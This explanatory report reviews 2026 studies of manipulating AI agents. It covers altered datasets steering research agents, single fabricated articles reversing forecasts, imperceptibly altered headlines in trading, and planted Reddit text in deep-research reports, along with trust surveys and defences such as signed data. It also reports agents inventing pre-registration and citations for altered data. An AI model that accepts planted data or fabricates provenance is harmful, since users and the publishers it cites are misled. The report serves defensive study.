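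Undisclosed use of a chatbot does not prove that a paper's data are false. The study warns that Google Scholar lists such papers beside properly reviewed research and gives users no useful way to separate them. It describes the risk of "evidence hacking", a coordinated attempt to manipulate the evidence that society relies on, but reports no case of it. The search also found only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrases, which someone planting a false result would presumably delete. Retracting such a paper may not remove it from the web. The 20 health papers in the study were available at 46 web addresses, so an AI system could still find a copy after the journal had withdrawn the original.

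## Altered datasets and news in the work of AI agents, 2026

When a chatbot quotes a percentage from a web page, the user can open the page and see the number. An AI agent can analyse a dataset and report a result that may not appear on any page.

Suppose Portugal's statistical office had found that 20% of small firms used chatbots last year and 26% this year. Somebody posts a copy of the office's table in which the 26 has become 62. The consultant then asks an agent how fast chatbot use is growing. From the original table, it would calculate

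(26 − 20) ÷ 20 = 30%

and from the altered copy

(62 − 20) ÷ 20 = 210%

Both calculations are correct. If the consultant read the agent's code line by line and ran it again, she would still get 210%. Searching the web for that figure wouldn't help, because nobody has published it.

Many checks on agents look for mistakes in their work. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses the right database but leaves out a filter, and argues that users need to be able to inspect the computation as well as the answer. Such errors are common even when nobody has tampered with anything. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), one data agent made 405 errors without any warning across 1,054 tasks, and a system designed to expose such errors still made 289.

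Inspecting an agent's steps can reveal a missing filter, but in the consultant's case every step is sound. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a check that exposes made-up numbers by tracing each sum of money in an agent's answer to data the agent received. An altered number would pass this check because it is in the file, and the paper concludes that plausible false values cannot be detected without an outside reference.

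### Five topics and 450 runs

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether an outsider could steer scientific research by altering data that agents find for themselves. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, where a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo declared that "doubt is our product". Companies that wanted to create such doubt had to pay for studies and ghostwriters, and find academics willing to lend their names. The researchers asked whether someone could now create it by posting one altered dataset, which honest scientists' agents would then download for their research. They say nobody has yet observed this threat in practice.

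They took genuine data on five topics and made two altered versions for each, pointing in opposite directions.

| Topic | What the genuine data suggest | What the altered versions suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has changed little in recent years | The gap has grown, or shrunk, since 2021 |
| Immigration and fertility in the EU and UK | The two are not strongly related | Rising, or falling, immigration drives down fertility |
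| Generative AI and motivation | Using AI for one task lowers motivation for the next, unaided one | It raises motivation, or lowers it even more |
| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The rate for Black drivers has stayed about the same | The rate has fallen, or risen, since 2018 |
| Self-driving cars in California | By raw accident counts, they are safer than human drivers | They are more, or less, likely to have serious accidents |

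The alterations included changed values, invented additions and misleading descriptions of the data. The researchers put the files on four data-sharing platforms, including GitHub and Kaggle. They kept the files private so nobody else could download them, and built a search tool that made the files look public to the agents. One researcher altered the data, and another independently wrote the research requests.

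Each topic had three requests. The shortest was a single neutral sentence, the second added some direction on method, and the longest asked for a critical analysis. None mentioned a particular dataset. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respectively. The researchers repeated each combination five times:

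3 agents × 5 topics × 2 versions × 3 requests × 5 repeats = 450 runs

The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84% of runs. In 49.56%, its false findings reached the final report without a caveat, and in another 9.8% they appeared with a caveat or some doubt about the data. Altering the data in either direction worked about equally well, so a manipulator could apparently choose which conclusion to promote.

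Agents flagged a problem in 27 runs (6%). In 23 of those, they attributed it to poor methods or reporting errors. In the other four, they recognised deliberate tampering.

Gyevnár and colleagues describe the 49.56% as false conclusions, but their scoring rule also counts reports that contain false statistics but draw no false conclusion from them. The share with a false conclusion and no caveat is therefore probably somewhat lower, though a false statistic is enough for a manipulator who only wants a number quoted.

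Gemini reported false findings without a caveat in 62.0% of its runs, Claude in 55.3%, and Codex in 31.3%. Codex flagged problems most often, in 11.3% of runs, compared with 4.7% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini.

Asking for a critical analysis reduced false conclusions from 61% with the shortest request to 27% with the longest, but apparently did not make the agents better at spotting tampering. The share of runs in which an agent flagged a problem rose only from 3.3% to 6.0%, which could be chance. With the longest request, the agents downloaded the altered file less often. When they did download it, they dropped it more often, usually because it did not suit the kind of analysis requested.

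The rate of false findings reported without a caveat also varied by topic, from 36% for self-driving cars to 69% for AI and motivation. The researchers suggest that the requests about self-driving cars encouraged doubts about method, while the agents had less established knowledge about AI and motivation to compare with the false data.

The 84% download rate may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers told the agents to try their search tool before the open web. The agents still had to choose among many datasets, and they also looked for data in spot checks without that instruction. All five datasets were tables on social questions, so the results may not apply to medicine or physics, where agents may have firmer knowledge and a manipulator would need more expertise.

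### When agents doubt the genuine data

In some runs, an agent found both the genuine dataset and the altered one. Comparing them could have exposed the tampering, but agents sometimes questioned the genuine data and accepted the altered data. The researchers had encouraged this by describing the altered data as an improvement on the original, which they criticised. The consultant's agent could make the same mistake if the altered table came with a note saying that the statistical office had missed thousands of new firms.

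Some agents also hallucinated details that made the altered data look more reliable. One reported that the study was pre-registered, meaning that its authors had published their plan before collecting data. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper had cited the altered dataset, when the paper had cited only the original. A scientist who checked the agent's calculations but trusted its description of the source would have extra reason to believe the result. Gyevnár and colleagues give examples of these errors but no count, so it is unclear how common they were.

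### The provenance audit

The researchers then tested two defences in another 450 runs, all with the shortest request. For the first, they gave the agent a "scientist persona", meaning instructions to be honest, critical and statistically rigorous. For the second, they kept the persona and added an audit of provenance, the record of where data came from and what was changed. The agent had to

- look for credible publications that had used the dataset
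- check signs of use, such as downloads and citations
- look for statistical anomalies, such as impossible values
- compare the dataset with others on the same subject
- consider whether someone might have manipulated it.

| Share of 150 runs each | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False findings, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
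| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona, 16.67% of runs still produced false findings with no caveat. With the audit, none of the 150 runs did, although agents still used the altered data in 60 of them. In 13 runs, the report included false findings but also a caveat or some doubt about the data. Zero in 150 is a strong result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

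Comparison with other datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating. Each step up in that check's risk score was associated with about 648 times the odds of a final high-risk rating. The odds ratio was about 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for publications and 30 for signs of use. The explicit warning about manipulation was not the strongest predictor, but it may have helped by making the agents consider tampering.

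The agent based its final rating on the same five checks, so those ratios show which checks influenced the rating most, but not how much tampering each check would catch by itself.

Comparing data with other sources would work well for the altered Portuguese table, since the office's original gives 26. It would help much less with an invented survey in a data void, where there may be nothing to compare it with. People can more easily fake signs of use, by inflating download counts or creating accounts to promote a file.

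The audit advised against using a genuine dataset in three runs, a false alarm rate of 2%. These datasets contained real anomalies, so a suspicious pattern does not prove tampering.

The three agents also tended to miss different cases, so counting a dataset as flagged if any of them flagged it raised detection from 30.7% to 72% with the persona and from 77.3% to 96% with the audit. Using several agents this way is also likely to produce more false alarms.

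### One false news article

A false report can do similar damage when an agent uses news to forecast an event. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) studied a manipulator who knows the forecasting question and can publish articles but has no access to the model or its search tool.

The researchers tested five forecasting models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 yes-or-no questions about sport, politics and economic releases, the latter drawn largely from prediction markets, where people bet on events. For each question, the forecasting model could search a fixed archive of genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast date. The researchers then had a language model write a report of an invented event that favoured one answer.

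Under the first protocol, the researchers placed the false article at the top of the material the model read. Of the forecasts that had contradicted the article, 82% switched to its side on share questions and 74% on the others. Political forecasts switched in 88% of cases and sports forecasts in 51%. Forecasts also vary from run to run, and 17% of the opposing share forecasts switched when the researchers repeated the question without a false article.

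As a control, the researchers put a genuine article in the same position. It changed 22% of decisions about shares, compared with 64% for the false article. On the other questions the rates were 17% and 52%. Adding another document therefore does not fully explain the effect. But the false articles were written to bear on the question, while the genuine ones were other news from the same period, so the control does not show that models find a false report more convincing than an equally relevant true one.

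The models could not reliably tell false articles from genuine passages. When asked about each passage separately, they labeled 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. When forecasting, they rarely questioned whether a passage was genuine. With a system that searched once, the model's written explanation relied on the invented event in 95% of cases and doubted it in 6%.

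The second protocol tested whether a system would find the article by itself. The researchers added the article to the archive and let three systems search it. One system ran a single search. The other two were rebuilt from published descriptions of systems already in use. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts, while xAI's Grok system averages eight forecasts.

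| System | Runs that found the article | Share forecasts reversed | Sport | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17–33% | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88–98% | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| Grok system | 83–97% | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

The two larger systems found the false article in about 90% of runs because they searched more widely. On share questions, the AIA Forecaster reversed no more forecasts than the single search, but the single search found the article in only 17% of those runs, so most of its reversals were ordinary variation. The archives held only about 2,900 to 4,500 short passages, so the real systems might find a planted article less often on the live web.

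The AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted weak sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, such as when only one report mentioned the event. These doubts rarely affected the forecast because the system let the supervisor replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. The models also did not become cautious when the researchers gave them two false articles that contradicted each other. In the single-search tests, 83% of explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction.

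Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar weakness in small open models. A single planted article moved 56% of opposing forecasts to its side. The effect was nearly the same whether the researchers labelled the articles as coming from major news agencies or obscure websites. Keeping only the most relevant articles made the problem worse, because planted articles written for the question passed that filter more easily than real news.

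### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions and normally gets about 50 right. A manipulator with no inside knowledge guesses the answer to each question, also getting 50 right, and plants an article supporting each guess. The forecaster now gives the manipulator's answer 90% of the time.

On the 50 questions where he is right, it gets 45 right. On the other 50, it is right only when it ignores him, which gives 5 more:

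(50 × 0.9) + (50 × 0.1) = 45 + 5 = 50

The forecaster still scores 50%, but it is now right on 90% of one half and 10% of the other. It would score the same if it followed his guesses 60% or 100% of the time, as long as half of them were right.

Zhang and Stadie found this pattern on the share questions. Overall accuracy went from 48% to 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed in the wrong direction and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed in the right direction.

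An investor who checked only the average would see nothing wrong, even though someone else was now choosing most of their bets. That person could profit by buying or selling first if enough investors followed the same forecasts.

The average hides the damage only if the forecaster was already about as accurate as the manipulator. If the forecaster normally got 70 of the 100 questions right, a fall to 50 would be easy to see. At 48%, the share forecasts were no better than tossing a coin, so they had little accuracy to lose.

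In Lu and Zhang's results, the effect of manipulation on forecast accuracy depended heavily on which answer the manipulator promoted. The correct answer was "yes" for only 15% of their questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Five planted articles favouring "yes" worsened one forecaster's average score from 0.184 to 0.432. Articles favouring "no" slightly improved it, to 0.177, because "no" was usually right, so a good score does not rule out manipulation.

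### What protecting a forecast costs

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. One, passage filtering, uses a model to check each retrieved passage and remove those it classifies as fabricated. With filtering, 23% of opposing forecasts switched, down from 74%. But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles in the control test. This is a serious drawback for a forecaster, who reads the news mainly to learn about recent events.

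Partitioned retrieval, which combines answers drawn from separate groups of documents, cut reversals from 82% to 14%. However, modest changes to the attack could get past either defence alone. Using both worked better, but less well as more articles were planted.

The combination discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read and needed 48 model calls for each forecast, compared with one for the simplest system. Even when nobody had planted anything, it changed 29% of decisions, while rerunning the undefended system changed 9%. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%.

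Partitioning also requires control over the collection of documents. Someone running a private news archive can do this, but a system that searches the open web can only use the filter.

### Altered headlines in automated trading

A manipulator can change a genuine headline instead of inventing a story. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways that people would not see but that would change how a language model read them. Some alterations stopped the model from recognising the company's name, while others made it read good news as bad.

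Researchers simulated 14 months of trading in ten large US companies, using a program that combined price forecasts with a model's analysis of headlines. The program earned 19.22% with genuine headlines. The researchers then repeated the simulation thousands of times, each time altering the headlines about one company on one day.

The average return fell by 3.67 percentage points with the first kind of change and 3.18 with the second. The worst loss was 17.7 points. A single day could matter this much because one changed trade affected how much money was available for later trades. The same effect could also raise the return, in one case by 4.58 points.

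Even after the worst loss, the program made a small profit. As with average accuracy, its owner could see this result and have no reason to suspect tampering.

The effect varied widely between models. The first kind of change moved returns up or down by an average of 0.5 points for OpenAI's o3, 2.0 for GPT-5 and about 4 or more for three models designed for finance. The finance models had earned the most with genuine headlines, so choosing a model by its returns in ordinary testing would have meant choosing one of the most affected.

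Rizvani and colleagues also surveyed 27 people working in financial technology. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a bad automated trade, and nine thought it very realistic. The researchers had approached the respondents privately, so the sample may not represent the industry, and the answers are not evidence that such attacks are happening.

False news doesn't always change a trading agent's decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment, AutoRedTrader, in which 69% of false news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports a higher attack success rate of 62% over 10,000 simulated decisions. It argues that a defence must check where an article came from, because genuine news has the same signs of credibility as fabricated news.

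Without a record of the data and news an AI agent used, an investigator would struggle to connect a bad trade to the headline that caused it. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies of AI agents in finance generally control which data were available on a given date, but almost none record the inputs behind each decision and where they came from.

### User comments in research reports

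Deep-research agents run many searches and turn the results into a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that searches on related questions often returned the same pages from sites such as Reddit, where almost anyone can post, so searching widely may not protect an agent from a single bad page.

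The researchers tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 topic areas, including restaurants, antivirus software and investments. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to a frequently retrieved page. They made this change only in the search results the agents received, so the false text never appeared on the live web.

The agents retrieved the altered page in 57–76% of runs, and the invented name appeared in 22–37% of all reports. In one report, an agent recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited Reddit. Among reports whose agents had received the planted text, an unknown cryptocurrency appeared less often (0–30%) than a roadside assistance service (45–100%).

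In a separate test of 460 questions about medical supplements, one system mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. After an early version of the research became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements said people were already attempting such manipulation there.

In the main tests, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and planted names instead of statistics. They also assumed that a planted comment would stay online long enough for a search engine to index it. They did not try to manipulate commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false material, but they found that user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. The first figure suggests that Gemini Deep Research has some exposure to planted text, but neither figure shows how often such text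 would end up in a report.

Zhang and colleagues could stop the attack by blocking eight user-content sites. The average quality score of one system's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but that score barely reflects which sources a report used. Blocking the sites also removes genuine first-hand accounts, which are often what people want when they ask how to cancel a contract or where to eat. Automatic screening was not a good alternative, because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments and a filter for odd wording would have removed more real comments than planted ones.

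## What manipulation does to trust in AI answers

Manipulated data can harm trust in two ways. People may believe a false figure, as the consultant does when she puts 62% on her slide. They may also learn that such figures exist and stop believing true ones. Jean Philip De Tender of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, warned of the second harm, saying that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all" (quoted in The News, *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*).

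Efforts to reduce misplaced trust can also increase unwarranted distrust. A general warning about AI answers might stop the consultant from using the 62%, but it might also stop her from using a sound unemployment rate. A false figure can mislead only the users who receive it, but news of a few hoaxes could make people distrust AI answers even if hardly anyone had received a planted figure.

### What an average hides

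Suppose AI answers are 95% reliable on nine questions in ten, and 60% reliable on the tenth, where sources are sparse. Overall reliability is

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.60) = 0.915, or 91.5%

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions, of which 900 are well sourced and 100 have few sources. It gets 45 of the well-sourced questions and 40 of the others wrong, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A user who cannot tell the two kinds of question apart can rely only on that average. She therefore trusts the well-sourced answers 3.5 percentage points too little and the others 31.5 points too much.

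The effect on her decisions depends on what is at stake. If a correct figure gains her B and a wrong one costs her L, an answer with reliability r is worth using when

r × B > (1 − r) × L, or L ÷ B < r ÷ (1 − r)

The limit is 19 for the well-sourced answers, 1.5 for the poorly sourced ones and about 10.8 for the average. If a wrong figure would harm her five times as much as a correct one would help her, she should use only the well-sourced answers, but she will use both kinds if she goes by the average. If it would harm her 15 times as much, going by the average will make her reject both kinds, even though the well-sourced answers are worth using.

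Manipulation can widen the gap in reliability between well-sourced and poorly sourced questions without changing the average much. If planted pages cut reliability on the poorly sourced questions from 60% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only two points, to 89.5%, because those questions make up a tenth of the total. A user who read about the planted pages and began treating every answer as 40% reliable would be right about that tenth but far too suspicious of the rest.

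### How reliable the answers are

The broadest test of AI answers about news is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), run with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

The 45% figure includes problems other than false information. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included missing links and links that did not support the text. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, with little difference among the four assistants (18–22%). Gemini's overall rate of 76%, about double that of any other assistant, was mostly due to poor sourcing.

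The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. They were also judging how products that compete with them for audiences treated their work. The results are also old, since ChatGPT was still running on GPT-4o. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the second round covered only 237 answers.

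The differences between questions matter more for calibrated trust than the average does. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Both answers are numbers, and a user would see them stated with equal confidence. But the number of hosts was settled, while reports of the death toll changed, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates.

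NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated fewer false claims in July 2025 than in June, possibly because there were fewer breaking stories that had not yet been fact-checked. Researchers at the Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about UK public services and found extremely high variance and a "long tail" of poor answers.

Users have also lost a useful warning sign, because AI assistants now rarely decline to answer. Assistants declined only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full EBU data, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of questions chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, while the rate of false claims roughly doubled. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more questions and searching the web also made chatbots more useful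 for some requests. But the best answer for the consultant would have been "I can't find a reliable figure."

In August 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors over five months of asking chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some errors came after the charity had published a fact-check, but some chatbots later corrected themselves and cited its work. Because the questions concerned known falsehoods, the 39 errors do not show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

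Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more ordinary subjects. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then examined the answers to 22 of the questions, on matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. However, some gave outdated figures as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Official pages exist on these subjects, so the fairly good results are weak evidence of how chatbots handle data voids.

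Most of the errors in these studies occurred without any manipulation. They show how much users should trust AI answers before anyone tampers with them, and how hard it is for users to notice when they should trust an answer less.

### Trust rises with use

Surveys give very different pictures of trust in AI depending on whom they ask. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey by a research centre at Oxford, reports that only 20% of people trust news from chatbots. The rate is 44% among people who use them and 17% among those who do not. About 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, and if those are the users in question, the overall figure works out as

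(0.10 × 44%) + (0.90 × 17%) ≈ 20%

The low average therefore mostly reflects the views of people with little experience of getting news this way.

Felix Simon, who worked on the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that trust was higher among people who use AI for a particular purpose. Among people in nine countries who looked up facts with AI, 75% trusted the results. For news, the share was 72%. The two surveys covered different countries and groups, so the gap between 44% and 72% is not evidence that trust rose during the year.

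British surveys show the same pattern. The consumer organisation Which? found in September 2025 that about half of AI users trusted its information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to two-thirds of frequent users. In Which?'s tests, two chatbots missed a wrong figure for the annual limit on tax-free savings. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that 43% of people who look up facts with AI every day rate their trust in chatbots at six or higher out of ten, compared with 3% of people who have never used AI.

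Good experiences could explain this, since most answers to everyday questions are probably right. People who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. A more troubling possibility is that users learn only from the errors they notice, and a well-planted false figure has no visible sign of being wrong. The consultant, for example, may count the 62% figure as another time the AI helped.

People who notice errors in AI answers report less trust. YouGov found that among Britons who use AI to look up facts, 21% of those who often encounter hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at six or higher, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never do. But distrustful users may check more answers and so find more errors, and some of those who report none may have missed them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* notes that automation bias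 makes such misses likely.

Noticing errors does not necessarily stop people from using AI. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of people in the US who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That audience has still grown since 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) finds that more US adults expect AI to affect them and society negatively than positively, yet *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

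### After people learn of an error

Surveys cannot show whether learning about manipulation causes people to lose trust. An experiment could, by telling some users that someone had planted a figure and then measuring how they rate later answers, including true ones. In the nearest result, from Ding and colleagues, participants who had a chance to notice an irrelevant citation did not trust later answers any less. Li and Aral did not test whether people who doubted a highlighted answer also came to doubt sound ones.

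Older research on forecasting suggests that people can lose more trust in a system than they should after seeing it make an error. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong. Those participants were less willing to rely on the model than people who had not seen it forecast, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative. Chatbot users may react less strongly because they rarely find out the right answer immediately.

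Research on misinformation generally provides more direct evidence for the second harm. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, advice on spotting falsehoods and news coverage of misinformation all made people less likely to believe false claims, but also more sceptical of true ones. The experiments did not involve AI answers, but they suggest that publicity about planted statistics could make people doubt genuine ones, particularly if it gives them no way to tell the two apart.

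No such effect has appeared in surveys of chatbot users so far, but some were done too early to detect one. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in January and February 2026 (Tobitt, 2026), before the StateGlobe experiment and NPR's investigation of sites posing as local news.

### The case that the danger is overstated

In the influential paper *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that AI would not greatly increase the harm from misinformation by making it more plentiful, better written or more personal. There is already far more misinformation than people read, and most of it reaches a small group who seek it out. Those readers care more about whether a story suits their views than about its quality. Tailoring a message to each reader makes it only slightly more persuasive.

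Later evidence supports much of this. Tailoring added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and Alyukov and colleagues found few false claims in chatbot answers about Kremlin-linked stories. The hot-dog hoax concerned a question almost nobody was asking. In NPR's audit, chatbots even handled foreign propaganda better than ordinary search engines did.

Counts of fake content do not refute the sceptics either. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people had seen tens of millions of times. But fact-checkers choose what to check, and people who see a fake don't necessarily believe it. Full Fact itself asks how many of these items cause harm.

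The growth in AI use is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. Simon reports that 51% of people in six countries now use AI every week, and one might expect that number to fall if manipulation had destroyed trust. But 64% of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. People can keep using something they doubt because it saves time. They will also keep using a system if they don't know it is misleading them, so growing use is evidence against widespread disillusionment but doesn't show that people aren't being misled.

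The Reuters Institute gives trust a larger role, because people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to get news from them, and use is higher in countries where trust is higher. That correlation is compatible with Simon's finding, since convenience may lead people to try a chatbot and satisfactory answers may then lead them to trust it.

AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people who get news from chatbots have asked them whether a news source is reliable.

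People who distrust AI in general would lose this benefit, but it depends on the model having true evidence to use. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded people less than true ones, so a manipulator who controls the evidence can use the same skill. The chatbots that corrected themselves in Full Fact's tests had a fact-check to cite, but no one has published a fact-check on the share of small Portuguese firms that use chatbots.

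The sceptics' argument about demand fits AI answers least well. It concerns people who look for misinformation, or at least choose to read and share it, whereas the consultant wants a true number. Avoiding dubious websites protects most readers from most false stories, but it doesn't protect her when the AI chooses the websites. She also doesn't have to seek out a chatbot to get an AI-generated answer, since 57% of Simon's respondents had seen or used one in a search engine during the previous week.

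The evidence therefore supports the sceptics more on mass persuasion and well-covered subjects than on narrow questions about numbers. The harm from manipulated answers to those narrow questions depends on how often people ask them, how often the answer contains a manipulated figure, and what people do with it. Researchers have measured how often manipulated figures appear only in experiments where they planted the material themselves, so neither side can reliably estimate the total harm.

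### Who bears the loss

A false figure first harms the user who relies on it and anyone who acts on her advice. When people discover the error, they can place much of the blame on organisations that did nothing wrong. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Respondents held both the AI company and the news organisation responsible. The question was hypothetical, and in practice people might react less strongly or not notice the error.

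AI systems do attribute such errors to real organisations. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as reporting and named Radio France as the source. An altered table could likewise lead an AI system to attribute the false 62% to Portugal's statistical office. A reader who learned that the figure was false might conclude that the office had made a mistake, and doubt its genuine 26% as well.

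Honest publishers can lose credibility when others fabricate data, even if nobody misuses their name. Suppose an AI system can cite 100 pages that each give a precise figure from a named survey, and readers cannot tell which surveys took place. If 2 of the surveys are invented, a reader should give each page a 98% chance of being genuine. If 20 are invented, the chance falls to 80%, although the honest publishers have changed nothing. A statistical office that loses its reputation cannot start again under a new name, as a fabricator can by registering another site.

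Publishers could win back some trust if readers saw how they had produced a figure, and survey data on this are slightly encouraging. According to the Reuters Institute, chatbot users who click through to a news source are more likely than search or social media users to do so to verify the information or learn about the source. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through from them, which is more than four in ten of those users. That is hard to reconcile with the 1% click rate in Pew's browsing data. The products differ, but people probably also overstate how often they click through.

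Overall trust in news is at its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. The University of Oxford reports that 37% of people now trust most news, and that trust fell in 29 of 48 markets over the past year. Publishers therefore have less trust to lose, though the survey does not show that AI, let alone manipulated AI answers, caused the decline.

AI companies' products keep gaining users, so the companies have so far lost less than the publishers they cite could lose. If a company made its chatbot answer more often that it had no reliable figure, users could better judge when to trust it, but the company might lose some of the 64% who come for a quick answer. False answers mostly harm people other than the company, which weakens its commercial reason to prevent them.

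## Safeguards that can expose a manipulated figure

The consultant's 62% passes through several stages before it reaches her slide, and someone could catch it at each one. Publishers can sign their data, search systems can compare sources, AI companies can check finished answers, and auditors and regulators can act afterwards. Most of these safeguards work better against altered figures than invented ones, because an altered figure has a genuine original to compare it with. An invented figure tends to get through unless someone asks who measured it.

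### Signed data

Anyone who posts an altered file can post a matching hash beside it, but a digital signature exposes the change. Suppose Portugal's statistical office publishes a table showing that 26% of small firms use chatbots. Its software computes the table's hash and signs it with a private key that only the office holds. An AI agent that downloads the table recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the office's public key. If somebody has changed 26 to 62, the check fails, and they can't produce a valid new signature without the private key.

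C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for attaching such signatures to files. The signed record, called a Content Credential, can show when and where someone made a file, which tools changed it and whether AI was involved. Most early users signed photographs. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, lists text, PDFs and AI model files among the supported formats but does not mention spreadsheets or databases.

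A valid C2PA credential shows that nobody has changed the file or its record since signing, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA says that a valid credential does not make the content true. The signer is now a piece of software or hardware, so a publisher that wants its own name attached must add a second signature. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, without judging the quality or truth of their work. Yesilyurt could have put valid signatures on every invented figure on StateGlobe.

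Credentials also get lost, because website software often strips them and anyone can remove them on purpose. C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark or a stored fingerprint that links back to the record, but neither helps once a model has copied a number into a sentence. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media. As long as few statistical offices sign their tables, a missing signature is weak evidence of tampering.

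If an office signed everything it published, an agent could reject any unsigned table attributed to it. This check would stop the altered Portuguese copy, but not a copy whose publisher presents it as an independent improvement on the office's data, as Gyevnár and colleagues did with their altered datasets.

IPTC says a publisher's certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the expense of signing comes from adding it to existing production systems. Publishers pay these costs, but the signatures protect their figures in AI answers only if AI companies check them.

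### Direct connections to official statistics

A model can avoid doctored copies by querying a statistical agency's own database. Agencies have begun to allow this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created in 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside data. The agency runs a program that turns the model's request into a database query and returns the result.

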